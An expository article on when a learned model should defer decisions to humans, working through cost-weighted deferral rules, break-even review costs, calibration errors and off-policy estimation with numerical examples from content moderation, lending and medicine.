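# When a learned policy should defer to a human, and how to count the cost of human attention

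## What it means for a learned policy to defer, and what human attention costs

A learned policy is a model fitted to data that picks an action or a label for each case it meets. Some learned policies can also defer, which means leaving the case to a person. A policy should defer when the person would decide the case better and the improvement is worth more than the person's time. The second condition is harder to assess because training data seldom include the cost of human time. The problem comes up in loan approval, medical diagnosis, fraud detection and bail decisions, and on a very large scale in content moderation.

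TikTok, for instance, runs every uploaded video through an automated system before the video is published. The system checks keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio for violations. If it finds none, the video goes up. If it identifies a possible violation with high confidence, it removes the video automatically, mostly in clear-cut matters such as nudity or youth safety. People on a safety team review the remaining suspected videos and decide whether to remove them.

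TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today, which drew on the company's disclosures under the EU's Digital Services Act. Moderators had a part in the other 6 million or so. The company reported 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. According to an earlier Social Media Today report, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct. The removal figures leave out both the videos that a moderator watched and left up and the violations that the software missed.

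### Four ways to divide the work

The deferral rule, or router, sends each case either to the learned policy or to a human. In TikTok's pipeline, it amounts to a confidence test on suspected violations. The deferral rate is the share of cases the router sends to humans.

To judge a router, we need to know the reward, which is the value of a decision's outcome before subtracting the cost of human work. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward is the accuracy. If a platform thinks that wrongly removing a news report is worse than leaving up a piece of spam, the two errors should carry different weights. Many decisions have no correct label, so we can measure their reward but not their accuracy. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that picks an interest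 rate for each microloan applicant and afterwards sees only the profit or loss at that rate.

The human cost, C(x), is the cost of one human decision on case x, measured in the same unit as the reward. Net reward is the reward minus the human cost incurred. To use the same unit for both, someone has to make a hard judgement about how many wrongful removals a moderator's hour is worth.

We can compare four arrangements. In a human-only arrangement, people decide every case, and in an AI-only arrangement, the policy does. In a combined system, a router sends each case to either a person or the policy, and whichever receives it decides alone. In the fourth arrangement, an AI-assisted human decides after seeing the AI's prediction, as when a judge reads a risk score before setting bail.

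People often confuse the last two, but they differ in cost. An assisted human still spends time on every case, so the AI saves money only if it makes the person faster. They also need different models. A policy trained inside a combined system can neglect the cases it will hand over, which makes it a bad adviser on those cases. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, criticizes most methods in the field for this. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, describe a design between the two, in which the machine chooses when to consult a person and then merges the person's answer with its own. In their experiments, simply adopting the person's answer, as a combined system does, worked better.

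### Why the better decider need not decide everything

By June 2026, AI did half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff, according to Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that AI was to take the lead only where it had consistently beaten the existing systems in tests. People were to keep making the most complex and high-impact decisions, including those on final appeals over disabled accounts.

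In November Meta said that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports this claim alongside accounts from Meta employees, who told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Neither side has published the case-by-case figures that would settle the matter. Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes than humans overall but more on certain kinds of posts, such as satire in Swahili.

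Suppose a policy and a human moderator each judge the same 100 posts, of which 80 are straightforward and 20 depend on satire or local slang. The policy gets 78 of the straightforward posts and 10 of the others right, for a total of 88. The moderator, who loses concentration on dull material, gets 70 and 17 right, for a total of 87. The policy is slightly more accurate alone, but if it handles the straightforward posts and the moderator handles the other 20, together they get 95 right.

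Suppose each correct decision earns 1 and each human decision costs 0.1. The combined system then nets 93, compared with 88 for the AI alone and 77 for the moderator alone. If each human decision costs 0.5 instead, the combined system nets 85, so the policy does better alone. The break-even cost of two arrangements is the cost per human decision at which they earn the same net reward. For the combined system and the AI alone, it is 0.35.

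Complementarity means that a combined system earns more than either the human or the AI alone. In the example, it holds at the lower price and fails at the higher one, though the skill of the moderator and the policy is the same in both cases. It also depends on whether the router can recognise the difficult posts beforehand. If the router sent the moderator 20 posts at random, the system would get about 88 right, no better than the policy alone.

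Models and humans can err on different cases for several reasons. Wilder and colleagues list limited training data, limited model capacity, outliers, people's better perception or reasoning on some tasks, and evidence that only the human can see. Gao and colleagues add that people often adapt better to cases unlike anything in the historical data, and they cite pricing work in which humans did better than algorithms on quotes with unusual features. Humans, however, have systematic biases and off days. On two real tasks, classifying galaxies and detecting the spread of breast cancer in tissue images, Wilder and colleagues found that the team beat both the machine and the people working separately. They also cite other researchers' studies in which the potential for such gains existed but was difficult to exploit, so each application needs its own test of whether human and machine complement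 each other.

### What a human decision costs

Some human costs depend only on the case x, as the notation C(x) implies, but others depend on what else the person is doing or how many other cases are waiting.

The simplest cost of human attention is paid time. A moderator who spends two minutes on a video costs two minutes of wages, and a long clip in dialect costs more than a short one that plainly breaks the rules. This cost varies with the case x, but one can work it out from x alone.

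The same goes for gathering information. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a hypothetical skin-cancer model that passes a patient to a doctor, who can then run more tests. The cost of those tests belongs to that patient's case. Sometimes, though, the human gets the information by studying the case and concentrating. The effort cost is the personal cost to the human of doing this before deciding. It needs separate treatment because a person who bears it may choose to look less closely than the designer assumed.

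The cost of an interruption, by contrast, depends on the moment. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) modeled this cost for email alerts at Microsoft. It assigned a cost to each combination of a type of alert and a state of the user's attention, such as focused writing, casual conversation or travel. The software could not observe the user's state directly, so it estimated the probability of each state from the calendar, approaching deadlines, the sound in the room and the programs in use, then averaged the costs, weighted by those probabilities. The estimated cost of announcing the same message could therefore change within minutes. It also depended on which other messages were announced at the same time, because one alert that covers five messages may distract more than an alert about one, but it interrupts the user's work only once.

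Waiting also has a cost, which Horvitz and colleagues modelled as a rate of loss multiplied by the time until someone reads the message. The rate depends on the case. News of a competitive bid loses value quickly, and a notice about a meeting loses most of its use once the meeting is over. The length of the wait depends on when a single user next opens the inbox or, for a team of moderators, on how many cases are ahead in the queue.

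The remaining cost is the price of attention, which is the value lost elsewhere when a person whose time is scarce works on this case. It can't be determined from the case alone. Leitão describes a team in which one member is better than everyone else at every kind of case. A rule that gives each case to the best available person will fill that member's day with whatever arrives first, but it would be better to save that member for the cases where the others are most likely to fail.

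It is easy to double-count by adding wages to the cost of attention. When a salaried moderator's queue is empty, reviewing one more video costs the platform almost nothing extra, because it pays the salary anyway. When the queue is full, the wage may badly understate the cost, because the next video displaces another that needed a person more. TikTok's European moderation staff shrank by about 41% between October 2024 and the 2026 report. Unless the flow of cases to moderators shrank as much, this displacement cost rose for each hour of a remaining moderator's time, regardless of pay.

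### From rejection to deferral

The oldest version of the problem, C. K. Chow's 1970 study of pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input, hardly mentions a person. Each refusal has a fixed cost, larger than that of a correct answer and smaller than that of an error. The best rule is to refuse whenever the system's confidence falls below a threshold determined by these costs. When a machine read hand-printed forms, a clerk would key in the characters it rejected, and the cost of refusal represented the clerk's work. The model used the same cost for every character and did not account for characters that the clerk could not read either. In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri built the option to reject into the training of the classifier itself, again at a constant cost.

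A separate line of work examined the cost to the person more closely. Its email alerts notified the user only when the value of reading a message earlier exceeded the cost of interrupting. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used LookOut, a scheduling assistant, as a test case. LookOut read an incoming message and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing, depending on that probability and on the costs and benefits of each action. (In this literature "deferring" usually means postponing an alert, which is nearly the opposite of handing over a case now.) This work treated human cost in more detail than Chow did, and in some ways in more detail than most later work. But it left out the human's error rate, because the question was what the user wanted, and the user was the authority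 on that.

Madras and colleagues introduced an approach they called learning to defer. Their model either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks but may also be biased or inconsistent. Instead of a fixed penalty for passing, the training objective uses the decision-maker's loss on that case. They prove that the older fixed-penalty method is a special case in which the human's loss is the same on every example. In their skin-cancer example, suppose the model is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A fixed-penalty rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should keep them. Similarly, for fairness, a model should defer less often on a group the doctor is biased against. Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers because data on real decisions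 were hard to obtain and evaluate.

The main objective in Madras and colleagues' formulation counts the human's errors but not the human's time, though their proof allows an optional constant penalty for passing a case. Wilder and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each consultation. Many later studies set the penalty to zero or choose it by hand, and Leitão, reviewing the field in 2023, found that methods for teams of several experts did not account for how many cases a person can handle. With a penalty of zero, the router defers whenever the person is likely to do even slightly better than the policy. A penalty chosen by hand can determine whether the combined system beats the policy alone before anyone has measured anything. In the example of the 100 posts, a penalty of 0.3 favours the combined system and 0.4 favours the policy alone.

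## The deferral rule when the cost of a human decision is known

Suppose we know how well the human would do on each case, how well the policy would do, and what the human's decision would cost. Write H(x) for the reward we expect if the human decides case x and A(x) for the reward we expect if the policy decides it. Deferring then earns H(x) − C(x) on average and keeping the case earns A(x), so the router should defer when

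H(x) − C(x) > A(x).

The rule holds because the system's net reward is the sum of the net rewards on the separate cases. As long as no decision affects another case, taking the larger of the two amounts each time gives the largest sum. The argument works even when cases have no correct label. In the microloan problem of Gao and colleagues, who scale rewards from 0 to 1, x is what the router can see about an applicant. H(x) is the average return at the rates loan officers would offer such an applicant, and A(x) is the return at the policy's rate. If a loan officer would learn more by talking to the applicant, H(x) already includes the value of that conversation.

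We can also write the rule as H(x) − A(x) > C(x), which means the improvement from deferring must exceed the fee. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, mainly assumed a fee of zero but noted that the same analysis covers a fee c(x) that varies by case. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the rule for a constant positive fee. They studied a model that can defer to another model that uses more compute, but the mathematics is the same when the second decider is a person.

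This example has 1,000 cases in three groups. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every human decision costs C.

| Group | Cases | AI accuracy | Human accuracy | Improvement from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Medium | 300 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If humans decide every case, they get 570 + 270 + 90 = 930 right, for a net score of 930 − 1000C. The AI alone gets 582 + 240 + 60 = 882 right. The router should keep the easy cases even if human time is free, because the human is slightly worse at them. It should defer the medium cases while C is below 0.10 and the hard ones while C is below 0.30. The combined system scores 942 − 400C up to C = 0.10 and 912 − 100C between C = 0.10 and C = 0.30. Above C = 0.30, the AI decides every case and scores 882.

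Some routing mistakes matter much more than others. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong choice about whether to defer a case loses exactly the difference between the improvement from deferring and the cost of the human decision, C. At C = 0.06, keeping a medium case by mistake loses 0.04, deferring an easy one loses 0.08, and keeping a hard one loses 0.24.

### Turning minutes into reward

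A reviewer who is paid $60 an hour and spends 3 minutes on a case costs $3. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so before subtracting the $3 we divide it by the difference in dollar value between a right answer and a wrong one. The result, C, is 3/50 = 0.06 if that difference is $50 and 3/20 = 0.15 if it is $20.

When each error costs $50, the router defers the 400 medium and hard cases. The reviews cost $1,200 and prevent 60 errors worth $3,000, for a net saving of $1,800 compared with using the AI alone. When each error costs $20, the router defers only the 100 hard cases. Those reviews cost $300 and prevent 30 errors worth $600. The deferral rate falls from 40% to 10%, even though the wage, the reviewer and the software are the same.

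The same division appears in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements. Let q be the probability that the software has read a field correctly, r the error rate that remains after human review, c the cost of review and L the loss from an error. Review pays if and only if

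q < 1 − r − c/L.

For a reviewer with 90% accuracy and a $3 review, the threshold is 0.84 when an error costs $50 and 0.75 when it costs $20. The medium cases, at 0.80, lie between the two. If an error costs less than $3.33, the threshold is negative and review never pays, however bad the software is. A single confidence threshold for a whole document is therefore usually wrong, because the cost of an error, L, differs between an account number and a memo line.

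L must be the full difference in value between a correct decision and an incorrect one. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues give a correct decision a reward of 1 and an incorrect one a penalty of β, so the difference is 1 + β. A human either accepts the AI's recommendation or spends effort λ to solve the problem independently. If the human's accuracy is a, the human should accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). For a human who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, this threshold is 0.75. Dividing λ by β alone would lower it to 0.5, and the human would wrongly accept recommendations with confidence between 0.5 and 0.75.

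When nobody can agree on a dollar figure for an error, it may be easier to express the error in minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does this with an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4, a model from 2023. Without AI, they were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting, they were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. The AI saved 11.5 minutes but lowered accuracy by 24.5 percentage points, so the break-even value of an error is 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. If correcting a wrong answer takes longer than that, the consultants should have worked alone. The experiment tested assisted humans, not a combined system, but a manager using a router can also ask how many minutes of review they would give to avoid one error.

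### What happens as human cost rises

The table follows the three-group example as C increases.

| C | Human-only | AI-only | Combined | Cases deferred | Gain over the better single arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 930 | 882 | 942 | 400 | 12 |
| 0.048 | 882 | 882 | 922.8 | 400 | 40.8 |
| 0.06 | 870 | 882 | 918 | 400 | 36 |
| 0.10 | 830 | 882 | 902 | 400 or 100 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 780 | 882 | 897 | 100 | 15 |
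| 0.30 | 630 | 882 | 882 | 100 or 0 | 0 |

Three facts about these numbers hold generally.

*The best net reward never rises with C.* A fixed way of routing the cases that defers D of them and earns reward R before costs has a net reward of R − C × D. Plotted against C, this is a line that slopes down, or is flat if D is zero. The best net reward at a given C is the height of the highest line there. Since no line rises as C increases, the best net reward can't rise either.

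*The slope of the best net reward is minus the number of cases deferred.* Wherever one line is the highest, the best net reward follows it, so its slope is −D. In the example the slope is −400, then −100, then 0, changing at each cost where the router stops deferring a group. Jitkrittum and colleagues use the same correspondence, in which a router's deferral rate and error rate together determine one line. We can also use the slope to calculate how much reward is lost when C rises. Going from C = 0 to C = 0.15 lowers the best net reward by 400 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.05 = 45, from 942 to the 897 in the table. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's equivalent result from 1970, that the minimum risk of a system that may reject cases is the area under its rejection-rate curve up to the chosen threshold.

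*The gain from combining is largest where human-only and AI-only tie.* While human-only is the better single arrangement, a rise in C counts against it on all 1,000 cases but against the combined system only on the cases it defers, so the gain grows. Once AI-only is better, a rise in C doesn't affect it but still counts against the combined system on the cases it defers, so the gain shrinks. Human-only and AI-only tie when 930 − 1000C = 882, at C = 0.048.

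So a combined system is worth most to an organisation when staff alone and software alone would do equally well, after counting the cost of human time. If the AI is already more accurate overall, no positive cost makes the two equal, and the gain from combining them is largest when human time is free. This was true of the 100 posts in the previous section, where the gain starts at 7 and falls to zero at the break-even cost.

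The proofs assume that the human's accuracy doesn't change with the price, but they don't require a uniform fee. If some cases take longer than others, we can replace C with the hourly wage and D with the total hours deferred, and every step still works.

### A perfect human and a flat fee

Chow's rule is the special case in which the human is always right and every referral costs the same c. Then H(x) is 1, and A(x) is the probability that the policy's most likely label is correct. The inequality becomes 1 − c > A(x), so the system should reject whenever its confidence is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. With two possible labels, the system predicts "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, predicts "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects in between.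 Applying the rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. If c is 0.5 or more, the system never rejects, because the more likely of two labels is right at least half the time.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name for the general inequality, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a given method allows for human error.

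Leaving out human error lowers the system's earnings in the three-group example. At C = 0.15, Chow's rule refers every case with confidence below 0.85, which means the medium and hard groups. The system earns 942 − 60 = 882, the same as the AI alone, while the correct rule earns 897. At C = 0.02, Chow's rule refers every case with confidence below 0.98, which means all 1,000 cases, and earns 910, while the correct rule earns 934.

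If the human errs equally often on every case, we lower the threshold from 1 − c to the human's accuracy minus c, and the router still needs only the policy's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove more generally that confidence is enough whenever ranking the cases by confidence also ranks them by the improvement from deferring. The three groups meet this condition because the policy's confidence falls from easy to hard while the improvement rises.

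Now suppose the human got only 55% of the hard cases right. Deferring them would lower accuracy, while deferring the medium cases would still raise it. But any threshold on the AI's confidence that defers the medium cases also defers the hard ones. Jitkrittum and colleagues call this the specialist problem, and they describe a similar waste when the labels are noisy. The policy's confidence is low on such cases, but the second decider can do no better than chance either.

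### When misses and false alarms cost different amounts

The inequality also works when errors have different costs, as in medicine or fraud detection, where a miss usually costs much more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a case is positive. If the software labels the case negative, the expected loss is p times the cost of a miss. If it labels the case positive, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Referring the case to a perfect reviewer costs c. The software should refer the case when c is smaller than both expected losses, so when p is above c/(cost of a miss) and below 1 − c/(cost of a false alarm).

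Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, apply this to salmon in the Columbia River, which suffer when the water is warmer than 18°C. A model predicts from weather and river flow whether a day will be too warm. In their illustrative scenario, an expert review costs 1, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100. When the model predicts a safe day, the case should go to the expert if the chance of error exceeds 0.01. When it predicts a warm day, the threshold is 0.333. A rule with a single confidence threshold would send the expert far too few of the safe predictions or far too many of the warm ones.

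The band between the two limits exists only if c is less than the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. Otherwise, review is never worthwhile. For the salmon, the ceiling on c is 300/103, or about 2.9. If both errors cost 1, it is 0.5, the limit on Chow's rule.

When the reviewer can make mistakes, we add to the fee the reviewer's chance of error multiplied by the cost of that error, as Yu and colleagues do. With a perfect reviewer, the software should refer days when p is between 0.01 and 0.667. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the software can choose the alarm threshold that minimizes expected cost, that range shrinks to between about 0.014 and 0.134. Above 0.134, the software should sound the alarm itself, because the expected cost of a false alarm is lower than that of paying a reviewer who might dismiss a real one.

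The band of scores in which a policy should defer can depend on the penalties for errors. In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) trained a small neural network to detect diabetes using a set of 768 medical records and held the penalty for rejecting a case at 12.5. With penalties of 50 for a miss and 25 for a false alarm, rejecting was not worthwhile at any score. With penalties of 100 and 50, it was worthwhile for scores between 0.20 and 0.25. With penalties of 400 and 200, the band ran from 0.10 to 0.90, and the network rejected 70% of the diabetic patients in the test set and 57% of the healthy ones. Tortorella rewarded correct diagnoses by the network but gave no credit for the diagnosis a doctor might make after a rejection. With that credit, rejecting would have become worthwhile at lower error penalties.

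### Break-even thresholds in recent work

Several papers from 2026 turn the inequality around and ask how expensive review can become, or how fallible the reviewer, before deferring stops paying.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels instead of a single one and guarantees that the sets contain the true label at a chosen rate, here 90%. The ordinary method guarantees this rate only across all cases, so it can still fail on rare ones. On records of truck component failures, it reached its overall target while its sets contained the true label for fewer than 1% of the actual failures. Singh and colleagues therefore use a version that guarantees the rate separately for positives and negatives. The software decides when the set holds exactly one label,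 and a human decides when it holds both or neither.

Their break-even review cost is the amount by which deferral reduces the cost of errors, compared with a fully automatic classifier, divided by the share of cases deferred. The formula assumes a perfect reviewer. They tested the method on 15 datasets from fields such as credit, fraud and medicine. With the cost of a false alarm at 1, the break-even review cost rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50. They also modeled a reviewer who makes mistakes by adding the reviewer's error rate times the cost of the error to the cost of deferral. Under their standard settings, deferring still saved money as long as the reviewer erred on fewer than 18% of cases.

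The 4.35 figure looks too high. When a false alarm costs 1, software can flag every doubtful case as positive and lose at most 1 on each, so reviewing one can't be worth 4.35. The ceiling from the salmon example is 0.83 when a miss costs 5 and 0.98 when it costs 50. The higher figure probably reflects a weak baseline, since the automatic classifier set its threshold using the models' own probabilities, some of them badly calibrated. Other averages in the same paper also suggest a lower value. With a miss costing 10, the average cost of errors fell from 0.340 to 0.021 per case while humans took 71.9% of the cases, which implies a break-even of about 0.44.

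This kind of break-even cost is also an average over all the deferred cases. In the three-group example, a router that always defers the medium and hard groups prevents 60 errors with 400 reviews, so it breaks even with the AI alone at a cost of 0.15 per review. But medium cases are worth reviewing only up to a cost of 0.10, and hard cases up to 0.30. Someone who knew only the average would wrongly defer medium cases at costs between 0.10 and 0.15, and wrongly leave hard cases to the AI at costs between 0.15 and 0.30.

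*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) starts from the opposite case, in which people review every transaction. Automating some of the work saves the fee for each review avoided, but the company loses money to fraud that the software approves and a reviewer would have caught, and it annoys honest customers whose payments the software blocks. It also gains a little from blocking fraud that a reviewer would have missed. Dividing the losses minus this gain by the number of reviews avoided gives the fee per review above which automation saves money. This threshold is lower when reviewers are less observant, because they would have caught less of the fraud the software approves and missed more of the fraud it blocks.

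The break-even point can also be expressed as an accuracy. Yu and colleagues prove that referring a fixed set of cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. This is hard to achieve when misses are penalized so heavily that the router refers many days on which the model is probably right. In their test, the model was right on 93% of the referred days. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

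### When the estimates are wrong

A real router has only estimates of H(x) and A(x), and learning them from past decisions is a separate problem. Many methods use the policy's confidence as A(x) and assume that the human is perfect. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes both assumptions and lists them among its limitations.

A policy's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the policy is right, so that the policy gets 80% of cases right when it reports 80% confidence. Suppose that in the three-group example the AI is overconfident and reports 0.90 on the medium cases. The human then appears to add nothing, so the router leaves those cases to the AI. At C = 0.06 this loses 12 of the system's 918 units, or $600 per thousand cases when an error costs $50. Underconfidence can be worse. If the AI reports 0.85 on the easy cases,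 where it is right 97% of the time, the router refers all 1,000 cases to the human and earns 870 units, compared with 882 for the AI alone.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy. Yu and colleagues measured the harm on the river data using a deliberately overconfident model. Routing by raw confidence had a daily cost equal to that of 1.478 reviews. Using a separate estimate of the model's error risk, fitted to its past mistakes, reduced the daily cost to that of 0.566 reviews.

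For the main model, which was well calibrated, using the extra estimate instead of raw confidence raised the cost from 0.416 to 0.567 per day and the share of days sent to review from 31% to 44%. This happened even though the extra estimate ranked the model's errors slightly better. The rule compares a probability with a fixed threshold, so the probability itself has to be accurate, as well as the ranking. If the threshold is 0.01 and the true probability is 0.005, an estimate of 0.02 sends the day to an expert unnecessarily.

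Calibration can also fail when a model is used in a new place. When Yu and colleagues applied the Columbia River model at ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, yet the confidence rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. The rule did not have the lowest cost at any station. At eight of the ten, the method with the lowest cost was a crude safeguard that flagged the data as unfamiliar and sent every day to a simulated expert who was always right.

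False confidence can also affect the person who receives a case. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers worked from prompts that stated the costs of checking and of errors. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% but 30% of the drafts were wrong, a reviewer checked less and let more errors through.

Overrating the human causes the opposite mistake, too much deferral. Yu and colleagues simulated a reviewer who was right 70% of the time. A router built as if the reviewer were always right deferred on 44% of days, at a cost of 1.994 per day. A router built with the true accuracy deferred on 36.8% and cost 1.563. Software that used no reviewer and sounded the alarm at a lower probability cost just 0.596. With these error costs, a 70% reviewer is worth consulting only when the predicted probability of a warm day is between about 0.027 and 0.034. The second router still deferred too often because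 it compared the reviewer with a model that predicted a warm day only when that probability passed one half.

A measured figure for human accuracy can also become wrong within a few months. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) proves that the best rule keeps the same form when the human's accuracy changes over time, but it has to use the accuracy at the moment of the decision. Suppose the accuracy of the reviewers in the three-group example falls from 0.90 to 0.82 on the medium cases, perhaps because the experienced ones have left. They are still 0.02 more accurate than the AI on those cases, but the fee is 0.06, so every medium case the router still sends them loses 0.04.

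## Learning the deferral rule from past human decisions

A router usually has to estimate H(x) and A(x), the expected rewards from the human and from the policy, from records of past decisions. Each record contains some facts about the case, the action a person took and the reward that followed, but not the rewards other actions would have brought. For example, a microloan lender that offered an applicant 12% never learns what 9% would have earned. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) gives two more extreme examples. A court can observe a rearrest only if it released the prisoner, and a child-welfare agency finds evidence of maltreatment only if it opens an investigation. Researchers call such records bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler learns only the payout of the machine he played.

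H(x) is easier to estimate than the policy's expected reward. The file consists of human decisions, so the average reward on similar cases is a reasonable estimate of the reward people will get on the next one. But the policy would often have acted differently from the person, and the file doesn't record what reward that action would have received.

### Judging a policy by someone else's decisions

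The standard remedy is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity, π₀(a|x), is the probability that the human takes action a on a case like x, and π(a|x) is the probability that the policy takes it. We multiply each recorded reward by π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) and average the results. If the policy would take an action twice as often as the human did, each record of that action counts double.

The weights cancel out the effect of how often the human chose each action. For a given x, the human chose action a in a share π₀(a|x) of the records, and each of those records has the weight π(a|x)/π₀(a|x). Together they contribute π(a|x) times the reward to the average, as they would if the policy had made the decisions.

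Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The human picks each half the time, and the policy picks the better one with probability 0.9.

| Recorded action | Share of records | Reward | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0 |

The estimate of 0.9 for the policy is correct, even though the policy has not yet decided any cases. The human earns 0.5 on average, or 0.4 if we subtract 0.1 for the human's attention, so the router should give these cases to the policy.

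The estimate is right on average but noisy. If 7 of the first 10 records show the good action, the estimate is 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26, more than any policy could earn. With 100 records, its standard error is 0.09, compared with 0.05 for the human's average reward. The noise grows as propensities shrink. If a policy always takes an action that people took once in a hundred cases, each record of that action gets a weight of 100. In their 2021 experiments, Gao and colleagues capped the weights at 10. A cap reduces the noise but biases the estimate. In this example, a cap of 10 would cut the rare action's contribution to a tenth.

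Most organisations don't know their staff's propensities, so they have to estimate them by training a classifier to predict which action the person took. The classifier's errors carry over into the weights. If it estimates the probability of the good action as 0.6 when the true value is 0.5, the estimate for the policy falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

The method also depends on three assumptions.

*Ignorability* means that nothing outside the recorded facts influenced both the human's choice and the reward. Suppose loan officers offer low rates to applicants who seem reliable in conversation, and the file has no field for that impression. Low rates will then look more profitable than they are, and the estimated reward of a policy that offers them to everybody will be too high. The data alone generally can't reveal the problem, so someone who knows how the officers work has to judge whether it exists.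 The assumption also excludes a common reason for deferring, that the person can see something the software can't. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2025) relaxes the assumption with a model that limits how far hidden factors could have shifted the human's choices.

*Overlap* means that the human had some chance of taking every action on every kind of case. If an airline agent never offers double the fare to a passenger with a short delay, weighting the agent's past decisions cannot show what that offer would achieve. The estimate treats the reward of an untried action as zero, so it is too low by the policy's probability of taking that action times the action's true reward.

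*Consistency* means that an action has the same expected reward in the records as it will have when the policy takes it. This could fail if applicants respond differently to a 9% offer explained by a loan officer over the phone than to the same offer in an automated letter.

Overlap often fails because people are sure of the answer, as moderators may be when they remove every post of a certain kind. For choices between two actions with two possible rewards, Gao and colleagues suggest assuming that the action nobody took would have earned the lower reward. They tested this on 1,471 Twitter posts that crowd workers had checked for hate speech and offensive language, with a maximum reward of 0.5 per post. The workers averaged 0.478 on the 463 posts where one answer had an estimated propensity above 0.99, but only 0.038 on the 132 posts where the more likely answer was between 0.5 and 0.6. Near-unanimity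 was therefore a good sign of a correct answer. With 70% of the posts used for training, filling in the missing rewards raised the policy's total from 76.4 to 104.0. A system that combined the policy with human workers, trained the same way, earned 102.8, so adding people brought no gain even with their cost set to zero.

The repair also reproduces any mistake the workers share. Gao and colleagues prove that, with correct propensities, the bias this adds to the estimate is no larger than the loss from the workers' consistent errors. This guarantee is weak when a whole team has the same prejudice.

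### An objective with the human cost inside it

Gao and colleagues combine the weighted estimate with a router. Let d(x) be the probability that the router sends case x to a human. Each record i has a case xᵢ, an action aᵢ and a reward rᵢ. Training looks for the router, and in one version also the policy, that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ { d(xᵢ) × [rᵢ − C(xᵢ)] + [1 − d(xᵢ)] × [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × rᵢ }

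The first term is the human's share, which needs no weights because the recorded reward came from a human decision. The second term is the policy's share, which uses the weights above. The human cost C(x) appears only in the first term, so it counts only for the cases the system defers.

Averaged over many records of the same kind of case, the expression in braces becomes

d(x) × [H(x) − C(x)] + [1 − d(x)] × A(x).

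This expression is linear in d(x), so it is highest at d(x) = 1 if H(x) − C(x) is greater than A(x), and at d(x) = 0 if H(x) − C(x) is smaller. With enough data and a flexible enough router, maximizing the sum therefore gives the deferral rule of the previous section, without a separate model of H(x) or A(x). In the two-action example, the expression is 0.4d + 0.9(1 − d), which is highest at d = 0. If the human picked the good action 98% of the time, the human's net reward would be 0.88 at C = 0.1, and the router would still keep the case. At C = 0.05, the net reward would be 0.93, and the router would defer. A trained router usually gives values between 0 and 1, and in use the case goes to a human when d(x) is above 0.5.

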